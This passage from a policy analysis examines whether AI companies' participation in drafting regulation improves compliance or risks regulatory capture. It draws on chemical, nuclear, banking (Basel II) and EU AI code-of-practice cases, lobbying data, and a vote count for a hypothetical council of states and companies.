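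Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three general obstacles to self-regulation programmes. Poor performers may join for the sake of appearances (adverse selection), members may reduce their efforts once they have the label (moral hazard), and all companies in an industry share its reputation whether or not they did the work (free riding). Helping to write a code solves none of these problems, because a company that helped can sign the code and leave the effort to others as easily as one that didn't.

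### Self-regulation with an inspector behind it

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power. Nuclear plant operators have an association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sets standards and assesses its members. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than the chemical association, and they competed less because the government regulated their business. It also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then made its own inspections and, in one case, ordered a shutdown.

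In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly concludes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties. He adds that they include forums where members can discuss and create new rules as circumstances change. King therefore sees some value in participation, but alongside outside pressure and checks.

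In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the chemical industry replied that it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. These changes may have improved members' compliance, but that would be weak evidence that companies comply better with rules they helped write, because verification alone could explain the improvement. Similarly, nuclear operators may have obeyed the institute's standards because they felt the standards were their own, or because they were worried about how the commission would respond.

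### Negotiated rules in the United States

American government agencies have also let companies help write binding rules. In *negotiated rulemaking*, an agency sets up a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff, who try to agree on a draft. The agency normally proposes that draft as its own and invites public comment before adopting a final rule. Early supporters hoped that people who had agreed to a rule would be less likely to sue over it and more likely to comply with it.

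*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) tested the claim that negotiated rules lead to fewer lawsuits, mainly at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had used negotiation most. Opponents had gone to court over six of the EPA's twelve completed negotiated rules, compared with 26% of all EPA rules between 1987 and 1991 and 35% of significant rules under two major statutes. Coglianese found no analysis behind the long-standing claim by officials and scholars that about 80% of EPA rules ended up in court, which had made negotiation look like a great improvement. He also found that negotiation saved little time, since the twelve rules took an average of 1,013 days, compared with 1,108 for a sample of substantial EPA rules.

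One of the six was a 1994 rule on cleaner petrol. The committee's consensus did not prevent legal challenges from inside or outside the committee. The American Petroleum Institute, which had a place on the committee, sued within ten days of the final rule's publication because the agency planned to publish data about individual refiners. An association of tank truck companies, which had no representative on the committee, sued because the rule made its members liable for the fuel they carried. Venezuela and Brazil then successfully challenged the rule at the World Trade Organization over its treatment of foreign refiners.

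*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) takes a much more favourable view. It reports a study by Langbein and Neil Kerwin, based on interviews with participants in eight negotiated EPA rules and six conventional ones. People who had negotiated were more satisfied with the final rule, even after the researchers allowed for how much it benefited each participant's organisation. They had also learned more, with some 62% mentioning new knowledge of the technical facts, the issues or other parties' positions, compared with 17% in the conventional group. The negotiated group named other participants as a source of learning nearly four times as often as they named the agency.

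These findings give some support to two of the possible reasons for better compliance. People who exchange that much information could write a rule that fits practice better, and people who are satisfied with the process might feel more bound by the result. But participants also rated the process more highly when the rule was good for their own organisation, so lenient rules probably contributed to their satisfaction.

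The two studies disagree largely because they measure different things. Coglianese counted lawsuits and the days rulemaking took, while Freeman and Langbein give more weight to whether participants accept the rule as legitimate. Freeman and Langbein report that negotiated and conventional rules drew lawsuits at roughly equal rates in the Kerwin and Langbein study, which does not suggest that negotiation reduces litigation.

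Philip Harter, an early advocate of the method, disputed Coglianese's count. He argued that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and included a negotiation that the agency had abandoned. By Harter's count, negotiation shortened rulemaking by about a third. He added that where people had sued, the agency's final rule had departed from what the committee agreed. Coglianese answered that outsiders had sued over provisions that the participants accepted, and *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (Coglianese 2001) still held that the method had not fulfilled its promises. There are only a dozen rules in dispute, so reclassifying one or two changes the result noticeably.

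The rules themselves also differed somewhat. In the interviews, 58% of participants in negotiated rules said the issues included compliance and implementation, compared with 39% for conventional rules. Participants in conventional rules more often mentioned the standard itself, such as how strict it should be or when it should start. Agreement is presumably easier when someone else has already decided how strict the rule will be.

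Neither study measured whether companies obeyed the rules once they were in force. Coglianese mentions compliance in a footnote as a possible benefit that is difficult to measure. Whether a company sues over a rule or praises the negotiations doesn't establish whether it will follow the rule. So the best-known American experiment with co-written rules provides little evidence on whether companies comply better with rules they helped write, which is the question that matters most for premise 3.

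### How AI companies kept their White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, such as testing models for dangers, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September, and Apple followed a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all sixteen companies. Its four authors divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two authors scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

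The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had had only about five months to act. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The scorers counted only public evidence, so some of those companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

The highest scores were often for commitments that required little. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no such models and so met the commitment automatically. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a clear arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The 92% average alone is therefore a very misleading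 measure of how much the commitments changed what companies did.

The commitments also fitted some companies badly. Firms that mostly do not develop models promised to protect model weights, because all the companies signed much the same text. The scorers recommend tailoring commitments to each company's role, and a company's advice could help with that.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Participation could explain the gap, since the first group probably had more influence on the wording. But six of those seven were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they had larger safety programmes to point to. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. The scorers suspect that the commitments were a better match for the first group's existing practices.

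The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index is newer and includes companies that did and did not sign the Seoul pledge. The non-signatories could serve as a rough comparison group, but they include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are based in a different country from most of the signatories. The index also grades general safety practice rather than compliance with a particular rule. Scores like these can show that a company has broken a promise, or at least published no sign of keeping it, but not whether it would have behaved differently under a rule that officials wrote alone, because nobody has scored the same companies under such a rule.

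### When participation is likely to help

The industrial cases suggest that companies follow their own rules when someone checks compliance, violations have consequences, the industry has few firms, and outsiders can see what those firms do. The table compares frontier AI with the two older industries.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals in the 1990s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
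| Somebody checks | Industry institute, with a public regulator behind it | Companies assessed themselves | Mostly the companies themselves; some outside tests |
| Breaking a rule has a cost | The regulator could order a shutdown | Expulsion, which the association had never used | Embarrassment for pledges; fines under some state laws |
| Few firms | Yes | No, about 180 members and many more outside | Yes, about twenty in the Seoul pledge |
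| Visible conduct | Inspectors could visit the plants | The law required reports of toxic releases | Released models partly; internal ones hardly at all |

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in the number of firms but in little else. AI developers compete fiercely, whereas regulation protected nuclear operators from some competition. AI developers' conduct is also harder to observe than that of chemical companies, whose emissions were public. A researcher repeating King and Lenox's study on AI would find no equivalent public record of how each developer tests and secures its unreleased models.

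The independent audits in September's White House commitment and the Illinois law could change this. With good audits and real penalties, a co-written rule would probably work quite well, but so would a rule that officials wrote alone. Company participation in drafting would then be justified only by the extra compliance it produced, like the 14 points in the students' experiment, and that gain could easily be smaller than what was lost when companies argued provisions out of the text.

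### A test for AI

The obvious experiment would be to choose half of the developers at random to help write a rule, apply the rule to all of them and compare compliance. With twenty companies, the result would be too imprecise. If nine of the ten drafters complied and only six of the other ten did, a gap at least that large in the drafters' favour would occur by chance about one time in seven, even if participation had no effect.

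A better design would compare how well each company complies with rules it helped write and rules it didn't. Suppose officials plan a code with 40 requirements, 20 on testing and 20 on security. They randomly assign ten companies to help draft the testing part and another ten to help draft the security part. All twenty must then follow both parts. Auditors who don't know which companies drafted which part check every company before the drafting starts and again a year after the code takes effect.

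If helping to write rules makes companies more willing to comply, each group should improve more on the part it helped write than on the other part. General carefulness couldn't explain that difference, because a careful company would be careful about both parts. Lenient drafting couldn't explain it either, because a lenient requirement would be just as easy for the companies that hadn't drafted it. Companies may also write their existing practices into the code, so the early audit is needed to avoid counting those practices as improvements.

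The design would still not show whether the companies had weakened the code for everyone. To test this, officials would write and seal their own version of all 40 requirements before meeting the companies. Independent engineers, without knowing who had written which version, would later estimate how much risk each would remove if companies fully obeyed it.

Suppose the engineers find that the companies' version requires 20% less. Compliance would then have to be a quarter higher than under the officials' version, for example 75% instead of 60%, to achieve as much. Nobody would observe compliance with the sealed version, since it never took effect, but each group's record on the part it didn't write would give a rough idea of how companies treat rules written by others.

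## Regulatory capture: what it is and how to detect it

If independent engineers found that a code companies had helped write would remove 20% less risk than a version officials wrote alone, critics would accuse the companies of capture. The critics might be right, or the companies might have persuaded officials to drop requirements that cost far more than they were worth. Premise 4 is that the gains from company participation outweigh the risk of companies skewing the rules in their own favor. Nobody can test that premise without a way to tell whether companies have skewed a rule or improved it.

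### Defining capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, because a government can do things for a company that the company cannot do for itself, such as keep competitors out. His examples included state limits on truck weights, which helped the railways, and occupational licences, which help people who already have them.

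Stigler also thought that researchers should infer a rule's real purpose from who gains and who loses. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture far too easy to find because, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, almost any rule benefits somebody. They are also wary of treating a good story as evidence. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, since the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision even though its supervision was almost entirely nominal. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted, although scholars have often quoted it as evidence that the railways captured their regulator.

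On Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture happens when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who claims that it has happened should therefore:

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
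- show that the industry meant to bring about the shift, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The public interest is the hardest part to define. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests one way, which is to infer it from the laws the legislature has passed and treat capture as a departure from a statute's purpose. This doesn't help if the industry has already captured the legislature. An international forum also usually has no statute to compare its rules with, though it may have published its aims.

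Suppose officials plan to require two months of outside testing before a developer releases a model. The table shows how capture differs from three things people often confuse with it.

| Case | What the developer does | What happens to the rule | Capture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Asks for one week of testing | Officials refuse, and it stays at two months | No, because nothing moved |
| Honest persuasion | Shows from its records that three weeks of testing finds the same flaws | Officials shorten it to three weeks | No, because the public loses nothing |
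| A rule that happens to suit industry | Nothing | Officials choose one week to save their own staff time | No, because the developer didn't cause it |
| Capture | Knows that testing takes two months but tells officials that a week is enough | Officials shorten it to one week | Yes, if this happens repeatedly |

A developer might also sincerely believe that a week of testing is enough, and be wrong. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, because they require the industry to push knowingly against the public interest. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition, which requires only that industry influence lead to a policy against the public interest. The narrower definition is fairer for accusing a company, but the broader one is more useful for deciding whether companies should have seats, since a week of testing misses the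 same flaws whatever the developer believed.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it *weak* if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and *strong* if the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. Premise 4 could therefore be true even if companies weakened every rule they helped write, as long as the resulting rules were better than what governments would have achieved alone. Carpenter and Moss add that capture often results in fewer or weaker rules, which they call *corrosive* capture, whereas Stigler worried mainly about industries that wanted more regulation.

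### How companies influence AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of them in the United States, and asked which channels of industry influence mattered most. The experts included congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None of them worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models.

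Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than anything else. Companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China. According to one AI ethics researcher, they also drew attention away from police and military uses by keeping it on generated text and images. Companies can also supply a ready-made standard. Interviewees worried that Anthropic's safety policy and the White House commitments would in effect set the agenda for regulation. Something like this happened when California turned part of the Seoul pledge into law. That may be capture or a good idea spreading, and we can't tell which just from where the idea came from.

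Ordinary advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and control of information came up in nine. Companies can withhold facts, as OpenAI did when it published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. They can also move an argument into technical detail, where officials are weakest. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Officials who know little about a technology ask those who know more. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that in AI these are the dominant companies, which have a stake in the rules.

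People also move between government and industry. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the French developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. An aide to US Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer left for Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Such moves are suspicious but hard to interpret, because governments also need people who understand the industry. Interviewees disagreed about how much the practice mattered.

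Research funding came up in ten interviews. University laboratories depend on companies for money and computing power, so they have a reason to study what companies find useful. One interviewee recalled asking a group of colleagues at an AI ethics conference, all critics of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share had. The same conference, which technology companies help to sponsor, later published *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a fierce attack on those companies, so sponsorship evidently does not silence everybody.

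The least visible mechanism is an outlook that regulators share with the industry. The status of AI executives came up in seven interviews. Politicians like to be near them and hesitate to question their technical judgement. *The Political Economy of Basle II*, a paper on bank regulation, calls the extreme case "a capture of minds", in which regulators come to believe the industry's arguments. It suggests looking for a mismatch between what the rules cover and where the market fails. In AI, a rule that left out unreleased models would create such a mismatch. That would be a reason to look for industry influence, though the drafters may have overlooked those models.

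### What studies of AI policy have found

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews predate most of today's AI laws.

To counter capture, the researchers recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding research independently, disclosing lobbying, enforcing ethics rules on job moves, and involving outside groups before officials draft anything. Most interviewees doubted that disclosure would be enough, and many thought there was no targeted remedy for a shared outlook.

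One theory of capture is that companies win by supplying more technical information than anyone else. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 2,664 public comments to US agencies on 40 potential AI rules and requests for information. The study used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

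Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. But a company that can meet an official privately has less need to put its best evidence in a public comment. The study also measures what information commenters supplied, not how agencies used it. Earlier research it cites found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but also that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

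Birhane and colleagues take the opposite approach and look for capture broadly. They list 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, most often attempts to shape public debate and ways of evading existing law. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. They say that they did not measure how much capture occurs. Many of their instances would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. For example, breaking copyright law may be worse than lobbying, but it doesn't in itself change the law.

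The most relevant argument about international rules is in *The Silicon Valley Effect*, where Arun (2025) argues that AI companies spread their preferences abroad through domestic laws and treaties that protect their products from regulation. The name echoes the "Brussels Effect", the European Union's ability to spread its rules abroad through the size of its market. If one country restrains AI companies, they can develop harmful products in another, so Arun concludes that states need harmonised international rules in the public interest. But such rules would also make capture more harmful, because a company that weakens an international standard may weaken it for every country that adopts it, rather than for one country alone.

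### Lobbying and election spending

In 2023 the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120%, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. That year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held were with industry.

The sums have since grown. For 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million lobbying the US federal government, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. These totals cover lobbying on every subject, so much of Meta's probably had little to do with AI.

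Election spending is larger. Birhane and colleagues cite pledges of tens of millions of dollars from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to promote "industry-friendly policies". Leading the Future, a fund that Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman support, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

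Spending of this kind is good evidence that companies are trying to influence policy, which is part of what Carpenter and Moss require to show capture. It doesn't show that the companies changed any rule, or that any such change harmed the public.

### Basel II

International bank regulation is a better test, because the regulators wrote down what they wanted before the banks had finished lobbying. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and regulators from rich countries, sets standards for how much *capital* banks must have. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses so that depositors don't have to. Under the first Basel accord (1988), a bank that lent $100 to a company needed $8 of capital. Because capital costs banks more than debt, even a small reduction in the requirement can be worth billions to a large bank.

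In 1998 the Basel Committee announced a review, and the following year it published its aims for a new accord, Basel II: to at least maintain the overall level of capital in the system, make competition between banks more equal, and cover risks more comprehensively. Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, argues that Basel II achieved none of these aims because large international banks got to the negotiations first.

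Their lobby group, the Institute of International Finance, had close ties to the committee. A former committee chairman had co-founded the institute, and its managing director was a friend of the chairman who oversaw most of the work on Basel II. Before negotiations began, the institute set up a body to advise the committee on the draft. The table, based on Lall's account, shows how the main proposals changed.

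| Subject | Regulators' early proposal | What industry groups wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of unpaid loans | Use outside credit ratings | Let large banks use their own models | Large banks may use their own models |
| Credit derivatives | An extra capital charge | No charge | Committee dropped the charge in 2001 |
| Market risk | One standard method | Banks' own models | Banks' own models, accepted in the mid-1990s |
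| Securitised assets | Link capital to outside ratings | Less capital for rated assets | Less capital for rated assets |

Economists at the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve had doubted that banks' internal models were ready, but by mid-2000 every member of the committee had accepted them. Smaller banks learned of this from the second draft in 2001, by which time, according to one of their representatives, the approach was "already set in stone". Developing countries also objected too late. Lall argues that early decisions become hard to reverse because regulators are under pressure to finish and banks have already invested in new systems. This applies mainly to technical rules that no legislature examines closely.

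An official US study then estimated that minimum capital requirements would fall by 15.5% on average for banks using their own models. In a later international study, requirements fell by up to 26.7% for such banks and rose by 1.7% for banks on the standard approach.

The case meets the first two parts of the test unusually well. The committee's published aims can be used as a measure of the public interest, and its own studies show that the accord did not meet them. The evidence that the banks caused the shift is also strong, at least for some provisions. A former committee member admitted that the industry had persuaded the committee to go too far in reducing the capital required for banks' trading, adding that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

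Intent is harder to establish. The banks argued that their models measured risk more accurately than the crude categories of 1988, and many bankers may have believed it, though they had reasons to doubt it. In one quarter around the time of the first draft, Bankers Trust reported five days of trading losses above the level that its model predicted would be exceeded on one day in a hundred. A quarter has roughly 60 trading days, so the model predicted fewer than one such day.

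Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, disputes the broader claim that the financial industry captured the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Drawing on archives and interviews with participants, Young agrees that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the committee but finds that access did not always bring influence. When it did, the rules sometimes became stricter. If Young is right, access alone is not enough to infer capture, and each provision needs its own evidence.

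Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, come closer to measuring influence. They used leaked records of the positions that regulators from Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States took on Basel II and Basel III. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's largest banks opposed it. The views of smaller banks made no difference, even where they had a larger combined market share, so it is unlikely that regulators were just protecting their national economies. The effect came from regulators who had previously worked at large banks. Negotiators delayed, diluted or dropped 11 of the 30 proposals, partly because the Basel Committee decides unanimously.

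These banks benefited from early information and sympathetic regulators. None had a vote on the Basel Committee or a formal place in its meetings, so denying AI companies seats would not by itself prevent capture.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts, among them Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. Nearly a thousand participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders, could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final code, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the most capable models.

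In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers had enjoyed privileged access to the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers attended separate workshops with the experts in charge, while most other participants had fewer chances for real discussion. The AI Act itself lets the Commission invite developers to help draw up the code, whereas civil society and others "may support the process".

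Carpenter suggests that the statute can be used to measure the public interest. The AI Act includes serious harm to fundamental rights among the risks that developers of the most capable models must address. Early drafts of the code required every such developer to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks to consider. The final version kept four compulsory risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation) and told developers to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Birhane and colleagues say the code was weakened at each stage until protections for human rights became optional.

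On discrimination, the code shifted away from a plausible reading of the statute. It's less clear that the code as a whole grew weaker. The safety chapter went from sixteen commitments in the third draft to ten in the final version, but the experts merged some of them. The final code also still generally requires independent outside evaluation of the most capable models, which is firmer than anything developers promised in the Paris declaration of November 2026.

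The evidence about why the drafters shortened the list is even weaker. Developers had a motive and an opportunity to ask for a shorter list. But the Trump administration also pressed the Commission to abandon the code, and some of the experts may have thought that a developer can't usefully test a general-purpose model for discrimination without knowing how customers will use it. A researcher could investigate the cause by comparing each change with the comments that came before it. If the drafters adopted developers' requests much more often than equally well-argued requests from others, there would be a case for capture as well as a complaint about access.

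About two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by the beginning of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying that the code introduced legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission and the member states endorsed the code as an adequate way to comply with the Act. Signing remains voluntary, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the duties in the Act that the code covers.

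Meta's refusal to sign the code is some evidence against complete capture, since an industry that had written the code for itself would presumably have signed it. It isn't strong evidence, because drafters can weaken a rule considerably and still leave it stricter than one company would like. Meta also gave up little by refusing, because developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways.

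### When companies ask for stricter rules

Defenders of company participation point out that leading developers sometimes ask for more regulation, as OpenAI did in California and both Altman and Amodei did at the Security Council. Under Stigler's theory, such requests can still be self-interested, because an established company can benefit from a rule that costs its rivals more. R Street, a free-market think tank, makes the same point about AI.

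Suppose a testing rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That would be a very small expense for OpenAI compared with what it spends on computing, but it would take half the budget of a start-up with $40 million a year. OpenAI might sincerely support the rule for safety reasons and also gain from it commercially. Its public statements would be the same whether its motive was safety or commercial advantage.

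Regulation that shuts out competitors may not be the main danger at the frontier. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run costs billions of dollars, because the cost already keeps most newcomers out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, and that other groups, such as lawyers and media companies, might also try to capture an AI regulator. More generally, Moss and Carpenter find that compelling evidence no longer supports the older view that powerful companies inevitably buy protection from competitors.

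Knowing who would bear the cost of a rule helps in interpreting a company's request for it. New York's RAISE Act exempts small developers from its main duties, so support for a law like that is hard to explain as an attack on start-ups. It also matters whether the rule would require the company to change its practices. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which costs them nothing and forces competitors to catch up. Some companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so their requests to the drafters matter more than their public statements.

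### Rivalry and closed doors

Companies' interests also differ, which should make it harder for any one of them to steer a rule. Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future, for example, are funding opposing sides in American elections. If officials hear from every company, each has a reason to expose the others' exaggerations.

Rivalry between companies can fail to prevent capture, as Basel II shows. Small banks had strong reasons to oppose the large ones, but they got involved only after the decision had been made. Rivalry also helps little where companies agree, and developers probably all prefer to limit their legal liability and choose their own evaluators. Trade associations can make the agreement look wider than it is. One interviewee called the appearance of industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it.

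A further reply is that excluding industry, or strictly limiting its role, would only hide its influence. Basel II supports this too. In 1995 the head of the banks' lobby group and the committee's chairman agreed to hold informal, strictly confidential discussions, so smaller banks could not hear the large banks' arguments or respond to them. If the large banks had needed to make their case in open meetings with published minutes, their competitors would at least have known about internal models before 2001.

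Giving AI companies a formal seat in rule-setting does not necessarily end their private contact with officials. It did not in Brussels, where developers took part openly in drafting the code and also had separate workshops. A company with a seat keeps its lobbyists, and its delegate learns things in the drafting room that help them decide which officials to visit next.

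## National champions and states that are represented twice

Companies in a forum can shape a rule to benefit their country as well as their industry. If eleven American companies sit beside the US government and vote as it does, the United States is represented twice.

A *national champion* is a company that a state owns, funds, protects or directs as an instrument of national policy. The term covers anything from a government laboratory to a private firm that depends on state contracts. For a forum, the important question is whether the government could decide how the company's delegate votes.

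### Ties between a company and its state

The ties below run roughly from the most to the least direct control over a vote.

1. Ownership. A majority owner can appoint the directors and replace a manager who votes the wrong way.
2. Golden shares, which carry special rights out of proportion to their size. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name a director. The US government took a golden share in U.S. Steel in 2025, with a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters.
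3. Party committees. The Chinese Communist Party's rules call for a party organisation wherever at least three members work. In a private company it can pass on the party's wishes, but it usually has no formal power to overrule the board.
4. Export licences. A government that can stop a company from selling abroad or buying chips has no part in its daily decisions but can threaten its whole business.
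5. Defence contracts. A company may fear losing them, but it can also turn them down.
6. Subsidies. Money already paid gives a government little hold, though the hope of more may help. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, describes Chinese subsidies to Huawei, ZTE and China Unicom as national champions.

This ranking suits ordinary business, but in an emergency an export order can matter more than a board seat, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

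| Developer | Main ties | Could its government direct its vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | Belongs to an Abu Dhabi government research council | Yes |
| G42 (UAE) | Chaired by the UAE's national security adviser; money from the state fund Mubadala and from Microsoft; needs US licences for chips | Probably, but Washington has leverage too |
| Zhipu (China) | Grew out of Tsinghua University; money from funds backed by Chinese cities | Probably |
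| DeepSeek (China) | Started with money from its founder's hedge fund | Probably, through regulators and the party |
| Mistral (France) | Mostly private investors, with a small stake for the state investment bank; works with the French armed forces | Only by persuasion |
| OpenAI (US) | Private investors; a 2025 Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million; the Stargate project | Not routinely, though export controls are a threat |
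| Anthropic (US) | Private investors; a similar 2025 contract, before the Pentagon excluded it | Not routinely, though export controls are a threat |

The Technology Innovation Institute is hardly a company, and including it would give the Emirati government a second seat. G42's vote would be difficult to predict on a question that divided Abu Dhabi and Washington, because the company agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems to keep its American partnerships.

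Who funded DeepSeek and Zhipu probably matters less than the fact that both are Chinese. A Chinese developer that defied Beijing on an important vote would risk its licences and its founder's position, whoever owned it. Mistral has the opposite problem as a French champion, because much of its appeal is European. Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reports that Mistral joined Airbus, BMW and other groups in a pledge to speed up AI in December 2026.

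Foreign states have also invested in the American developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, holds a stake in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund holds one in Anthropic. These minority stakes don't let either government direct the company, but they make it slightly less clear which country each company belongs to.

### Counting the votes

Of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, eleven have their headquarters in the United States, three in China, two in South Korea, two in the United Arab Emirates, one in Canada and one in France. If a council of twenty states, including those six, also gave each of the twenty companies a vote, and every company voted with its home state, the votes would be divided as follows.

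| Side | Votes among states alone | Votes with companies added |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 20 (5%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| China | 1 (5%) | 4 (10%) |
| South Korea | 1 (5%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 (5%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| Canada | 1 (5%) | 2 (5%) |
| France | 1 (5%) | 2 (5%) |
| Fourteen other states together | 14 (70%) | 14 (35%) |

A state's share of the votes grows only if it has more companies than the average, which here is one per state. Canada and France, with one company each, therefore keep the same share. The fourteen states without a company go from a comfortable majority to fewer votes than the American and Chinese sides combined.

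Shares understate the change, because a large bloc rarely needs many allies. Suppose each side in the table, and each of the fourteen other states, decides how to vote by tossing a coin. A proposal that the United States supports then gets a majority half of the time among states alone, and about 93% of the time with the companies added. If decisions need a two-thirds majority, the United States needs six other states to block a proposal in the first council. In the second, it needs only two more votes, which Canada and the Canadian developer Cohere could supply.

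The council might instead have two chambers, one for states and one for companies, and require a majority in each. The American companies would have eleven of the twenty votes in the company chamber, so they could pass or block any measure there on their own. The American government would have only one vote in the state chamber and would need other states' support to pass or block a measure there.

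If one American company votes with the other side, the remaining ten can't carry a proposal, though they can still block one. If two do, the remaining nine may not be able to block one. Adding DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign in Seoul, would raise the number of companies to 22 and the majority needed to 12, so the American companies could no longer carry a proposal alone.

The count also bases a company's nationality on its headquarters. Google DeepMind works in London but counts as American because Google owns it, so Britain has no company vote in this council. Above all, the count depends on the assumption that companies follow their home states, and there is evidence for and against this.

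### American companies that broke ranks

According to Government.nl's list, three of the eleven American companies from Seoul (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the 2026 Paris Call, although their government did not. Three American companies voting against the rest would have been enough to end American control of the company chamber, provided that all the companies from other countries voted with them.

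Google and Meta stayed out, so the American companies did not act together either. They may have objected to the text, wanted to avoid annoying the White House, or had some other reason, so their absence doesn't show that they supported their government's position.

The European Union's code of practice is a stronger case. At least five of the eleven signed it despite the Trump administration's opposition. They had a commercial reason to sign, since the law behind the code applies to them in a very large market. A company with customers in many countries has to satisfy several governments, and it doesn't always put its home government first.

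But the companies risked little by these departures. The United States had not forbidden anyone to sign in Paris, and its treasury secretary had joined the discussion. When the administration wanted something specific, such as a limited release of GPT-5.6 in June, OpenAI went along. If a council voted on a binding limit, American companies might also go along with their government. They seem free to disagree with it in public when it doesn't care much about the issue, so the assumption is stronger the more a question matters to Washington. The main exception is Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, which hurt the company.

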